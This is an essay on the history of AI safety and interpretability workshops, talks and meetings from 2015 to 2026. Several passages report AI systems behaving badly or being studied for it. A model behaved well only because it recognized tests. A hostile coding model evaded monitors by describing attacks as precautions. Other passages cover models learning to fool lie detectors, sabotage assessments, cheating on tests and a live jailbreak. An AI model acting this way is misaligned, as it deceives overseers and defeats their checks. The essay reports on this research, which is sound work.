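Zachary Lipton, who sat on another panel that day, thought both camps were arguing about an undefined word. Some researchers called a model interpretable because it was simple, others because each of its parameters meant something, and others because a second program could produce explanations for it afterwards. A linear model is simple, but it does not show which inputs are causes. The proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, 2017), list 25 papers on subjects including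 Amazon's catalogue, plant stress and drilled holes. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, complained that researchers invoke doctors who demand explanations but seldom ask real doctors what they want. He partly blamed the conferences, which published supposedly interpretable algorithms but rarely position papers questioning such claims. ICML opened its position paper track in 2024.

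The organizers of another workshop at the same conference admitted that researchers still had to show that their methods were useful in practice, and put "Now what?" in the workshop's title (NeurIPS's *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* (2017)). Safety researchers took some part in these early events. Dario Amodei, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, spoke at a third workshop that year, on interpretable models for safety-critical uses (Amodei (2017), in *Invited talk 6*).

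### Taking networks apart

Chris Olah, another co-author of *Concrete Problems*, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which he and colleagues at OpenAI first used publicly in March 2020. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) explains that Olah wanted to distinguish the work from saliency maps, then the usual way to explain an image classifier. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affected a prediction. It may show that a network relied on a dog's ears, but not what the network did with them. Olah and colleagues tried to recover the steps of the computation, much as a programmer might work out the source code of a finished program.

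A simple example is the induction head, which helps a language model continue a repeated pattern. Given the text ABABA, the model should predict B. Two of its attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in a text, work together:

1. A "previous-token" head adds a note to each position saying which letter came just before it. Both Bs now carry the note "after A".
2. The induction head, working from the final A, looks for positions with the note "after A". It finds the two Bs and copies B into the prediction.

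Attention heads turn match scores into shares of attention by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. Suppose a matching note scores 4 and anything else scores 0. The two Bs get e⁴ ≈ 54.6 each and the three As get 1 each, so the Bs receive 109.2 / 112.2, or 97% of the attention. If a researcher erases the notes, all five positions score 0, the Bs receive only 40%, and the head copies A more strongly than B. A researcher can make this change in a real model, and if the prediction fails as expected, that supports the claim about cause. Some researchers want an explanation to cover the whole path from input to output. By that stricter standard, the induction head is only a fragment, because it doesn't explain how the model recognizes that the text is repetitive.

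This research might help a developer who suspects that a model is behaving deceptively, though it would not help a doctor treating a patient. The organizers of the 2025 workshop listed detecting deceptive behaviour as one reason for the research (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025)).

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, people in this field shared most of their work until mid-2023 on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, and at invitation-only meetings. Some opposed formal publication because they feared that a better understanding of networks would help others build more dangerous ones.

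### Vienna, 2024

The first mechanistic interpretability workshop at one of the three main conferences took place at ICML in Vienna on 27 July 2024. The organizers accepted 93 of more than 140 submissions and offered prizes of $1,000, $500 and $250 for the top three papers (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024)).

Neel Nanda, one of the seven organizers, wrote on the Alignment Forum that the workshop was a lagging indicator of the subject's growing academic legitimacy. Organizers usually have reason to exaggerate what their event will achieve, so his remark is fairly good evidence that acceptance came first. Nanda and others in the field already had papers at ICLR in 2023, and the 140 submissions to the first edition show that many people were doing the research before the workshop existed. The subject therefore reached the main track before it had a workshop, the reverse of the usual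 order. Nanda's remark doesn't show how much the workshop helped afterwards.

Kiho Park and colleagues won first prize for a study of how language models represent categories. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Park and colleagues predicted that the direction for a broad category, such as "animal", would be at right angles to the direction that separates one kind of animal from another. A model could then change "dog" to "cat" without changing how strongly it represents "animal". They found this pattern across hundreds of concepts in two families of models.

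Much of the rest of the programme concerned how to tell a true explanation from a plausible one. The third-prize paper, by Claudia Shi and colleagues, devised statistical tests for the informal idea of a "circuit", a small part of a network that does a particular job. Circuits that researchers had built into a network by hand passed the tests, but those that earlier papers had reported in trained models passed only some of them.

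Aaron Mueller received an honourable mention for pointing out a weakness in the usual causal test. Suppose two attention heads can each produce the B in ABABA on their own. A researcher who switches them off one at a time sees no change and concludes that neither matters, although the model needs at least one of them. Switching off both would reveal this, but a model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs to test, and far more groups of three.

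The organizers also asked whether the methods were worth using. They acknowledged the criticism that researchers picked toy tasks that suited them, and invited papers in which mechanistic methods won a "fair fight" against simpler ones, such as further training.

### San Diego, 2025

Over 600 people attended the second workshop, at NeurIPS in San Diego on 7 December 2025, according to the proposal for the third (Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*). Olah, Kim and Sarah Schwettmann gave the keynotes.

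One paper there returned to adversarial examples, which had dominated safety workshops in 2019. *NeurIPS 2025* (2025), a presenter's account, summarizes the finding that attacks exploit "superposition", in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. For example, a network can fit three features into two dimensions by pointing them 120 degrees apart. Turning one on at strength 1 then lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5, because cos 120° is −0.5. An attacker can therefore hide a feature by strengthening its neighbour, without changing the feature itself. The finding also helps explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another, if both arrange their overlapping features in similar ways.

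The main dispute had begun a few days earlier, when Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chose problems that seemed important for safety and measured progress on "proxy tasks" with clear results.

Its main example was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on existing tests. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well because of it. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They could do this without knowing how the model recognized a test. Subtracting a direction can also disturb other behaviour, so such an experiment needs a comparison with random directions.

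The team also acknowledged its own mistakes. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, programs that try to undo superposition by rewriting a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The researchers had measured how closely the rewritten version matched the original without knowing how close a match they needed. When they tried the features on practical tasks, classifiers built on them mostly did no better on unfamiliar data, contrary to the team's prediction. The features were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

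Two days before the workshop, Leo Gao defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that a full understanding makes it much easier to find out what is going on in a network, and pointed to steady progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. Commenters criticized the DeepMind post from opposite directions. One doubted that Newton or Darwin could have explained in advance how their discoveries would be useful. Dan Hendrycks, who had long been sceptical of the approach, thought the failure "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the community for deferring too much to Olah.

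DeepMind's evidence is strong against sparse autoencoders as people were using them, but weaker against full understanding of a network, which the team says it cannot rule out. Proxy tasks are also of limited use for safety, because somebody has to suspect a problem before designing a task to measure it. Anthropic's researchers knew to look for a model's awareness that it was being tested. If a model had a dangerous goal that nobody suspected, a more complete understanding of the network might be the only way to find it.

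Boris the Brave wrote in *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025* (2025) that most of the main talks at the workshop were about the field's difficulties or offered a way forward, and found this interesting but not very uplifting. Schwettmann's talk had the same title as *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a post published that month which argued that both sides had missed something.

### Seoul, 2026

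The organizers of the third workshop, held at ICML in Seoul on 10 July 2026, built the programme around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious research. Their call for papers covered tools, applications, evaluations and theory, and for the first time welcomed papers already accepted by the main conference (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026)). A programme that includes both sides is healthier than one that assumes the method works, though a workshop nine years earlier had already raised the question of what should come next with the title "Now what?"

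The next day, at a different ICML workshop, Aya Ismail argued in a talk for the older aim of building models that people can understand (Ismail (2026), in *Interpretability by Design*). Caruana had recommended something similar for pneumonia.

### Did the two groups meet?

According to the official lists of organizers, no one who organized the earlier events below helped run any of the mechanistic workshops.

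| Event | Organizers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Human Interpretability, ICML 2016 | Kim, Malioutov, Varshney | – |
| Complex Systems, NIPS 2016 | Wilson, Kim, Herlands | – |
| Symposium, NIPS 2017 | Wilson, Yosinski, Simard, Caruana, Herlands | 25 papers in the proceedings |
| Human Interpretability, ICML 2020 | Weller, Xiang, Dhurandhar, Kim, Wei, Varshney, Bhatt | – |
| Mechanistic Interpretability, ICML 2024 | Barez, Geva, Chan, Geiger, Yin, Nanda, Tegmark | over 140 submissions, 93 accepted |
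| Mechanistic Interpretability, NeurIPS 2025 | Nanda, Arditi, Heimersheim, Soligo, Lee, Wattenberg, Wiegreffe, Geiger, Adebayo, Yin, Barez, Chan | over 600 attendees |
| Mechanistic Interpretability, ICML 2026 | Lee, Arcuschin Moreno | – |

The speakers were more mixed. Kim, who had helped start two of the early events, gave a 15-minute talk in San Diego summarizing 15 years of interpretability research (Kim 2025, in *Towards a Pareto Frontier of Interpretability*). Julius Adebayo, an organizer that year, had worked with Kim on an influential 2018 critique of saliency maps.

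The mechanistic researchers had worse relations with a third group, the language-processing researchers who had studied the internals of language models since about 2016 and had run their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, at language conferences since 2018. When the mechanistic researchers moved from images to language in 2021, they took up many of the same questions, often without citing the earlier work. Nanda, for example, credited activation patching, which means copying internal activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes, to a 2022 paper, although two other teams had used it in 2020. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that a prominent paper ignored about five years of relevant work, and others joked on social media about the yearly reinvention of old methods.

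The mechanistic researchers had complaints too. Language conferences restricted posting drafts online, which discouraged people used to publishing on blogs. Some may also have assumed that language researchers stayed away from their forums out of a lack of interest, when many did not know the forums existed. Nanda's popular guide distinguished mechanistic work partly by its culture and "research taste", which outsiders would find hard to learn from published papers.

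Saphra and Wiegreffe, who tell most of this history, come from the language-processing side, so their account may favour it. But they credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular, and say that established researchers adopted the word "mechanistic" partly because it attracted students and grants. Both have also taken part in the newcomers' workshops, Saphra as a panellist in Vienna and Wiegreffe as an organizer in San Diego. Work on sparse autoencoders has since reached the older venue, whose 2025 *Accepted Papers* include a benchmark for them. Safety researchers had taken up methods such as patching from language researchers, often without crediting them, and a few years later language researchers were taking up the safety researchers' new tools and sharing their enthusiasm.

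It is unclear whether interpretability has won over researchers outside the field. At an ICML 2025 workshop on "actionable" interpretability, where Kim and Schwettmann both spoke, someone asked the panel how to interest the many researchers who do not find the subject useful. One panellist replied, not very seriously, that there was no need to convince anybody (*Is interpretability for control or for science* (2025)). *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts 2025), written a few weeks later, describes reactions from outside the field as ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

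At least four workshops on the NeurIPS 2026 list are about interpretability, though none has "mechanistic" in its title. Two of them, both in Sydney, cover specific uses, one interpreting the behaviour of agents and the other making scientific discoveries with interpretable models. The other two are more general and have "interpretability" in their titles. The organizers of "Interpretability as a Science", also scheduled for Sydney, want more rigorous foundations for understanding language models, continuing the arguments in Vienna about evidence. "Interpretability for Discovery", in Atlanta, will be about finding new knowledge inside AI models. Wilson, Kim and Herlands hoped for much the same in Barcelona in 2016, and gave the example of a model that predicts crime.

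## 2018–2026: invitation-only workshops, unconferences and socials

Before ICML hosted a mechanistic interpretability workshop in 2024, researchers in the field shared some of their work at invitation-only meetings. Other safety researchers also meet outside the official workshops. A conference brings thousands of people to one city, so organizers can rent a room nearby and gather a hundred of them without submitting a proposal for review. They can also decide how selective to be.

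### Socials

Socials in the official programme are usually the easiest of these meetings to attend. For the ML Safety Social at NeurIPS 2022, Krueger and colleagues suggested topics such as concrete threat models (accounts of how an AI system might cause harm) and encouraged people to book one-on-one meetings. CAIS later rated the social the best value of the three programmes it assessed.

The social became a regular event. ICML's 2023 notice invited anyone "interested in or working on" the subject, including people who had only read the other guests' papers. Mazeika and Krueger, in *ML Safety Social*, report more than 150 people in the room at once at ICML that year and more than 200 at NeurIPS. In their notice for the 2025 ICLR event, also titled *ML Safety Social*, Tamirisa and Bharathi put attendance at the 2023 and 2024 socials across the three conferences at 150 to 300. The hosts reported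 these figures in notices advertising the next social, but even the lowest is about as high as attendance at a typical invitation-only workshop in this section.

The 2025 social was due to open with a half-hour panel on the state of safety research, followed by questions, drinks and snacks. The same conference had a second safety social, for which *AI Safety* (Pang and Plueckebaum, 2025) proposed discussions of policy and forecasting as well as alignment. In 2024, ICLR listed a safety social that was also open to policymakers and people who just wanted to learn.

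Some meetings called socials restrict who can attend. When the UK's AI Security Institute invited people for food and drinks during NeurIPS 2024, the host had to approve each guest. For the following year's party, the institute gave the address only to people who registered, and eventually offered a waiting list (UK AI Security Institute, 2025). The venue was a 20-minute walk from the convention centre, so people were unlikely to come in by chance. The restrictions may have had more to do with the size of the room than with whom the hosts wanted to meet.

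### Unconferences

At an unconference, participants propose and lead the sessions. OpenAI held one on machine learning in 2016, with two-hour blocks on broad subjects and volunteer moderators. The safety block turned into a long introductory question-and-answer session on value alignment, interpretability, adversarial examples and weapons. One of the session's three moderators described the event in the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI unconference on machine learning* (2016). The moderator had more interesting conversations there than at other conferences, but found the event noisier and preferred the small groups to the crowded popular ones.

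Two years later, Orpheus Lummis and Vaughn DiMarco planned an AI Safety Unconference for the last day of NeurIPS 2018. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) records a grant of 6,000 Canadian dollars, about US$4,500, for the event. The organizers wanted to bring together researchers "with and without safety backgrounds". The fund's managers based their decision partly on their own contact with some of the organizers and on the quality of the alignment organizations taking part.

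The unconference returned in 2019 and 2022. *AI Safety Unconference NeurIPS 2022* (2022), the announcement for the last one, describes a free, private event with room for 100 people, who had to fill in an application form and learned the exact location only after registering. Between nine and four, participants could lead a half-hour discussion, give a ten-minute talk over lunch, or meet one-on-one. An individual donor, Nisan Stiennon, paid for the event, and CAIS was a partner. The organizers recommended background reading, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which suggests that they still expected some newcomers. However, the employers they listed for confirmed participants were leading AI companies and well-known universities.

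The best evidence that the series changed anyone's work is a statement by Aaron Tucker, who attended in 2018 and 2022. Tucker said the first event "played a large role" in a decision to go to graduate school to work on AI safety. If about 100 people came in 2018, one such decision would be twice the rate of career changes that could justify CAIS's estimate for the 2022 social. But Tucker may already have been inclined to make that decision, and the statement comes from Manifund's *Horizon Events 2025*, a request for funding in which Lummis had an incentive to quote the most grateful guests.

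In 2024 Lummis's organization moved the unconference online. Horizon Omega's *Virtual AI Safety Unconference 2024 retrospective* describes four days of sessions spread over a week. Software scheduled the sessions according to what participants wanted to attend. The event had 400 registered participants, and 95% of those who answered a survey said it had been worthwhile on balance. Lummis estimated that it produced 30 to 100 new professional connections. Thirty connections would involve at most 60 people, or 15% of those registered. Going online let people attend without a flight or a visa, but most of them may have left without making a new professional connection.

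### The Alignment Workshops

The most selective series began in San Francisco in February 2023, with 80 machine learning researchers. Its organizers came from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University. The speakers disagreed, as they had at the 2015 symposium. Paul Christiano explained how misalignment could lead to an AI takeover, while Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, which would make a single-minded pursuit of power less likely. Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, recommended focusing on the medium term. The organizers later published recordings and transcripts that included the audience's questions and interruptions.

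FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit founded in 2022, has hosted the workshops since the second one. Its co-founder Adam Gleave attended the 2018 unconference and praised its small discussion groups. The dates below come from FAR.AI's *Past Events* page, and the attendance figures come from that page and the organization's summaries.

| Workshop | Date | Conference nearby | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
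| San Francisco | 27–28 February 2023 | – | 80 |
| New Orleans | 10–11 December 2023 | NeurIPS | 149 |
| Vienna | 21 July 2024 | ICML | 129 |
| Bay Area (Santa Cruz) | 24–25 October 2024 | – | 160 |
| Singapore | 23 April 2025 | ICLR | over 150 |
| San Diego | 1–2 December 2025 | NeurIPS | over 300 |
| London | 2–3 March 2026 | – | over 200 |
| Seoul | 6 July 2026 | ICML | nearly 200 |

The New Orleans programme had 12 talks and 25 very short lightning talks. In front of the audience, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, got GPT-3.5 to explain how to hotwire a car. Collin Burns presented OpenAI's experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, and Gillian Hadfield proposed a national registry of AI systems. More than 500 people came to the evening social. FAR.AI's summary, *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (2024), calls the workshop a catalyst that "brought AI alignment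 into the mainstream". That is hard to believe, because the workshop lasted two days, had 149 attendees and took place a year after the release of ChatGPT.

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $166,500 for the workshop, about 37 times the grant for the first unconference. If the grant covered the whole cost, the workshop cost about $1,100 per participant, compared with about $200 for the online ML Safety Workshop of 2022. However, other donors may have contributed, and some of the grant may have paid for the party.

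In Vienna, FAR.AI held three events with different kinds of admission. In *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*, Tan (2024) reports 129 people at the selective workshop, around 250 at an open social afterwards and nearly 100 at an unconference the next day, with 18 lightning talks and five discussion sessions. Researchers without an invitation could therefore meet the workshop's guests, but could not hear the workshop talks in person.

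In one of those talks, Nicholas Carlini warned alignment researchers not to repeat the pattern of research on adversarial examples, which had produced thousands of papers over a decade but little progress. He urged them to choose their problems and tests more carefully. Adversarial examples had been the main subject of the 2019 Safe Machine Learning workshop.

The Bay Area workshop that October was not held alongside a conference. *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (Tan, 2024) describes talks on monitoring untrustworthy models, reports on AI policy in Washington, Britain, the EU and China, and an evening conversation about the failure of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Micah Carroll presented the study of manipulative chatbots that was on SoLaR's programme seven weeks later.

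FAR.AI held a one-day workshop in Singapore with more than 40 presentations and office hours. According to *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), Mark Brakel described the tactics that big AI companies use to resist regulation, and OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke explained how the company prepares for dangerous capabilities. Daniel Kang presented a security test built from 40 real vulnerable systems. Agents could exploit about 10% of the flaws without an advance description of them, compared with over 50% on earlier, less realistic tests. Those figures are from early 2025, and agents have since become far better at hacking.

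The San Diego workshop drew the largest crowd, over 300 people. Much of the programme in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) was about safety measures that companies were already using. Sam Bowman of Anthropic described writing a 60-page report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its users or developers, which took six months and information from hundreds of people. Asa Cooper Stickland of the UK's AI Security Institute tested monitors meant to catch a hostile coding model. With the monitors set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless work, about 6% of attacks still succeeded, some because the model described them as sensible precautions, such as making a backup. The leading funders of alignment research also spoke on a panel.

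Governments had a larger part in the programme by the London and Seoul workshops. In London, two officials from the EU's AI Office explained its code of practice for companies that build advanced models (*London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026)). A panel in Seoul included members from the AI Office and the British and Korean AI safety bodies. Myuhng-Joo Kim of the Korean institute argued that the amount of computing power used to train a model is a poor trigger for compulsory safety tests, because a small specialized model can do real harm and an ordinary one becomes riskier once someone gives it tools. Kim wanted the trigger to also consider a model's abilities, autonomy, tools and number of users (*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026)).

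FAR.AI may now be replacing the series with events on policy. In mid-November 2026, its *Events* page listed two upcoming conferences on technical ideas for AI policy, in Brussels in February 2027 and Washington in April, but no Alignment Workshop alongside NeurIPS 2026. The series had skipped NeurIPS once before, in 2024.

### Off the record

FAR.AI's rules for the London Alignment Workshop and the Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026 make everything off the record by default, including messages on the event's app. The exceptions are when a participant explicitly agrees to be reported, or when a speaker in the main room chooses to go on the record and the organizers tell the audience. Journalists may attend but must wear badges, and nobody may publish a photograph of an attendee without consent. Anyone who breaks the rules may be removed and may not be welcome at future events.

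Despite these off-the-record rules, FAR.AI publishes long summaries and puts recordings of talks on YouTube. *San Diego Alignment Workshop* lists 32 sessions, which match the main talks and lightning talks in the summary. It leaves out the conversation with Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, the funders' panel, and the closing session with staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The list may simply be incomplete, but an outsider would probably most want to see these sessions, because guests could hear powerful people respond to one another.

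The breakout groups and private conversations leave no record, and they may matter most. *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026) is a newcomer's account of attending in London, written by a physicist by training who had worked in industry. The newcomer had three or four scheduled one-on-ones a day and was looking for a way to tell whether a model has really lost dangerous knowledge or only stopped repeating it. Two people independently recommended the same expert, who gave feedback as thorough as a paper review. Over coffee, another researcher suggested a possible collaboration. The account names none of these people, as the rules require.

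### Who gets in

Applicants to the London event had to describe their experience, what they hoped to learn and whom they wanted to meet. The newcomer belonged to a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety that accepts fewer than 1% of its applicants, but the organizers invited about 15% of the fellows who applied, or roughly four people. The rate for established professors may have been quite different.

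The newcomer thought this selectivity made people friendlier, because everyone had passed a certain bar and senior researchers were therefore willing to trust a stranger and give them time. This is an advantage over a poster session, where a well-known professor may avoid conversations because there are too many. But the newcomer came to the event through a safety fellowship. A robotics student with a good question but no safety contacts could fill in the same public form, but would have less relevant experience to list.

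Some speakers returned repeatedly. Stephen Casper, who studies how people can tamper with models, spoke at six workshops in a row, from Vienna to Seoul. Hadfield took part in five of the seven that FAR.AI hosted, and Yoshua Bengio gave three of the keynotes. But of the 24 speakers and panellists in FAR.AI's summary of the Seoul workshop, only nine appear as speakers in its summaries of earlier editions, and three of those nine worked for FAR.AI. The number of returning speakers may be higher, because the New Orleans summary does not name most of the people who gave lightning talks.

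Several of the speakers also came from outside the older alignment community. Yinpeng Dong, who spoke in Singapore and Seoul, belonged to the Tsinghua group that won the 2017 competition on adversarial examples. In Seoul, Maksym Andriushchenko, who had explained overconfident networks at the 2019 uncertainty workshop, presented a test of whether agents can train language models by themselves. Both men moved from robustness research towards questions about advanced AI, though they could have done so without an Alignment Workshop.

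### Is selection worth it?

The best argument for closed meetings is that people can speak more candidly in them. A company's safety researcher may know that an unreleased model cheats on its tests, but will not say so in a room where anyone might post the news. Outsiders cannot check how often such conversations happen, because the rules keep them private. Researchers are sometimes candid in public too. In Seoul, Dylan Hadfield-Menell admitted on the record that he and the rest of the safety field had been slow to take reward hacking seriously.

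An open workshop could adopt the same confidentiality rule, but it would be harder to enforce. FAR.AI can threaten to withhold future invitations, while the organizers of a one-off workshop at NeurIPS have no similar way to deter several hundred strangers from breaking the rule.

Organizers also hope that a small, selective meeting will attract senior people who would not come to an open one. FAR.AI quotes three of them. Anca Dragan calls the series "my go-to event in alignment", Brad Knox found it the most productive academic event for the time it took, and Bengio praises FAR.AI's conferences in general. All three have had a role in the series, Dragan and Knox on programme committees and Bengio as a keynote speaker, so their praise is weak evidence of what an ordinary guest gained. The summary of New Orleans mentions positive feedback but gives no figures. Many of the same people also speak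 at open workshops, so a selective meeting was probably not the only way to bring them together.

The main drawback is that people outside the network hear about results late or not at all. At the London workshop in March 2026, Stefan Heimersheim presented the Obfuscation Atlas, a study of how models learn to evade lie detectors when developers train against them. Guests heard about the paper four months before it received an honourable mention at ICML in July. Everyone else could read about it two weeks after the workshop, when FAR.AI published its summary, but results that people discuss only over dinner don't get a summary.

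A closed meeting can also lead attendees to think that most of the relevant work is represented there. *You should go to ML conferences*, a post addressed to people interested in AI safety, argues against this assumption. It counts about a third of ICML's best papers in 2024 as relevant to safety or alignment, and says that safety concerns partly motivate hundreds of other papers. The author thinks a conference offers more to learn in total than the forum LessWrong, though with more noise. FAR.AI's timing helps, since five of its eight workshops took place alongside one of the three conferences, and guests who had flown in for the private meeting could stay for the public one.

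## 2015–2026: keynotes, invited talks and tutorials

The Alignment Workshops let a few hundred invited guests hear dozens of speakers. At a plenary talk, which a conference schedules for everyone, one speaker addresses thousands of people, most of whom came for some other reason. *NIPS 2017 Notes* (Abel, 2017) reports 8,000 registrations for that year's conference. By contrast, attendees at this December's conference in Sydney will choose from about 24 workshops on each of two days, so those who pick one on safety will mostly be interested in the subject already.

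People who miss a good plenary talk can still hear about it in conversation. In 2017, Abel missed a morning of plenary talks because of meetings, but heard attendees discussing Ali Rahimi's talk throughout the conference. Rahimi, accepting an award for an older paper, had called machine learning the new alchemy and asked for simpler experiments and theorems. Most people Abel spoke to agreed, but a few objected that the methods Rahimi criticized work very well. Yann LeCun made the same objection publicly, pointing out that the steam engine came before thermodynamics, and argued similarly in that week's debate on interpretability.

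### Who chooses

The committee that picks the plenary speakers is made up largely of people from earlier committees. For the 2026 conference, NeurIPS (2026) first recruited senior members, most of whom had held similar roles before. They helped choose their teams, and the board reviewed the names. An invitation to speak on safety therefore reflects the judgement of established people in the field.

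NeurIPS's *Call for Tutorials 2026* (2026) asks for two-and-a-half-hour tutorials that a doctoral student from another area could follow. Each should give a balanced overview of a "sufficiently mature" subject rather than advertise the presenters' own results. The call also discourages topics that overlap substantially with a tutorial from the past two years. These criteria may delay both the first and second tutorials on a new subject.

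ICML both invited tutorials and accepted proposals in 2026. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Tutorials* (Vernade and White, 2026) describes how the chairs invited three tutorials and reduced 118 community suggestions to six topics. One topic combined safety with unlearning (making a model forget particular training data), watermarking and fingerprinting. The chairs then accepted seven of 52 proposals (13%), a lower rate than for workshops. Two of the seven were about proving theorems and one was about unlearning. An invited tutorial by Aaron Roth and Natalie Collina on calibration and its uses ended with alignment.

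### Kate Crawford on bias, 2017

Crawford's keynote, "The Trouble with Bias", began by addressing confusion over what "bias" means, since a system can be unbiased in the statistical sense but still biased in the legal or social sense. According to Abel's notes, one of her examples was police stop-and-frisk, in which 83% of the roughly 4.5 million people stopped were Black or Hispanic.

In a hypothetical example, two neighbourhoods each have 50 people carrying drugs. Police search 80% of the residents of one and 20% of the other, so they record about 40 offenders in the first and 10 in the second. A model trained on those records will correctly predict four times as many recorded offences in the first neighbourhood, even though the same number of people carry drugs in both, and it will appear accurate when tested on further police records.

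Crawford then distinguished two kinds of harm. Harms of allocation occur when a system denies someone a loan or a job. They are immediate and fairly easy to count, and researchers had concentrated on them. Harms of representation affect how people see a group. They develop slowly and are hard to put in a formula. For example, Google's software translated two Turkish sentences that used a gender-neutral pronoun as "she is a nurse" and "he is a doctor". A measure of allocation would miss this harm because the translation didn't cost anyone a job.

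Crawford argued that technical remedies, such as improving accuracy or scrubbing a dataset until it is neutral, leave out a large part of the problem because somebody has to decide what neutral means. Every classification comes from a culture. John Wilkins, a founder of the Royal Society, sorted the whole universe into 40 categories, and the labels in a modern dataset may look just as arbitrary later. She asked for tools to investigate unfair systems, serious work with other disciplines, and more thought about the ethics of classification. She ended with the US government's interest in software for screening people at the border, and asked whether there are things researchers shouldn't build.

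Abel, who counted Crawford's talk among the highlights of the conference, recorded no objections from the floor. The main disagreement came in 2020, after a program for sharpening blurred photographs turned a picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. LeCun blamed the training data, saying that the same program trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI ethics, replied that people could not reduce such harms to biased data. LeCun was probably right about the immediate cause, but someone had chosen the training photographs and thought them good enough, and Crawford wanted researchers to examine that kind of decision.

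Alignment received much less attention on the same stage. Near the end of his keynote on robots that learn, Pieter Abbeel listed "safe learning" and "value alignment" among the remaining challenges.

### From robustness to human feedback

Robustness moved up next. At NeurIPS 2018, Zico Kolter and Aleksander Madry gave a tutorial on adversarial robustness, built around the formula in which a network learns from the worst permitted version of each image. They explained three ways to deal with that worst case:

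- An attack searches for a damaging change. The true worst case is at least as bad as whatever the attack finds, and may be worse.
- An exact search finds the worst change, but takes far too long for large networks.
- A relaxation replaces the problem with an easier one whose answer is guaranteed to be at least as bad as the truth, though it may be much too pessimistic.

The first and third together give a range for a classifier's robustness. If it still classifies 60% of images correctly under the best known attack, and a relaxation proves that 40% of them are safe from every permitted attack, its true robustness is between 40% and 60%. Researchers who report only the attack result may be overstating how robust their defence is.

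At ICLR in May 2019, Ian Goodfellow gave a plenary talk on adversarial machine learning and Cynthia Dwork gave one on fairness. Alignment was again left to workshops such as Safe Machine Learning.

John Schulman spoke at ICML in July 2023 about proxy objectives, which are measurable stand-ins for goals that are too hard to measure. By then, millions of people were using a product trained on human feedback that Schulman had helped build at OpenAI. Schulman described training on human feedback as a chain of such approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get.

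The chain starts with what is good for the user. Developers replace this with what a paid rater prefers, then replace the rater with a reward model that predicts the rater's choices, and finally train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. Suppose that, in choosing between two answers, the rater picks the one that is really better 80% of the time, and the reward model agrees with the rater 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the reward model picks the better answer when both are right or when both are wrong:

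0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The two approximations are each fairly good, but combining them produces a mediocre one. The last step makes this worse because training favors answers with high scores, and the reward model overrates some of the highest-scoring answers. Schulman had measured this effect with Leo Gao and Jacob Hilton the year before.

This view is useful because it gives engineers something to do at each link in the chain, such as paying for more careful raters or stopping training earlier. It also assumes that the chain starts with a true objective. Stephen Casper and colleagues questioned this assumption the same month in a long survey of the method's limits. They argued that some of the method's problems are fundamental, including the attempt to represent a diverse society with one reward function. If users want incompatible things, even a perfect rater and a perfect reward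 model won't settle whose wishes count.

### Safety on the main stage in 2025

In 2025 all three conferences had plenary talks on these subjects. At ICLR in April, Dawn Song spoke about building safe and secure AI, and Kolter about building safe and robust systems. Both had first become known for work on security or robustness. Song then helped organize the 2022 ML Safety Workshop, and Kolter demonstrated a jailbreak at the 2023 Alignment Workshop.

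At ICML in July, Anca Dragan, who co-led the later stages of training for Google's Gemini models, returned to the subject of her talk at the 2016 reliability workshop. According to Conference Intel's *What to optimize for*, a machine-written summary, Dragan argued that the difficulty is inferring the reward people intend, which nobody can observe directly and which people's biases distort. The social scientist Frauke Kreuter took up the question Casper and colleagues had raised. According to Conference Intel's *Adaptive Alignment*, she asked what models are being aligned *with*, given that values differ between people and change over time.

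Safety reached the plenary stage by two routes. Dragan and Song had been active in safety workshops for years, and Schulman had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Crawford and Kreuter came from the study of society, independently of the workshops.

### The human-AI alignment tutorial

On the morning of 2 December 2025, the first day of NeurIPS in San Diego, four speakers taught a tutorial on alignment. NeurIPS's *Human-AI Alignment* (2025) lists five parts and a closing panel for the tutorial.

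Hua Shen gave the first two parts, an introduction and a session on keeping people involved in training. Shen had also helped organize that April's ICLR workshop on bidirectional alignment, so within eight months the subject had moved from a workshop to teaching for a general conference audience. Slides on NeurIPS's site, apparently from the second part, cover training on human feedback. They also include a complaint that work on responsible AI often involves very few humans, with examples of methods in which one model criticizes or attacks another.

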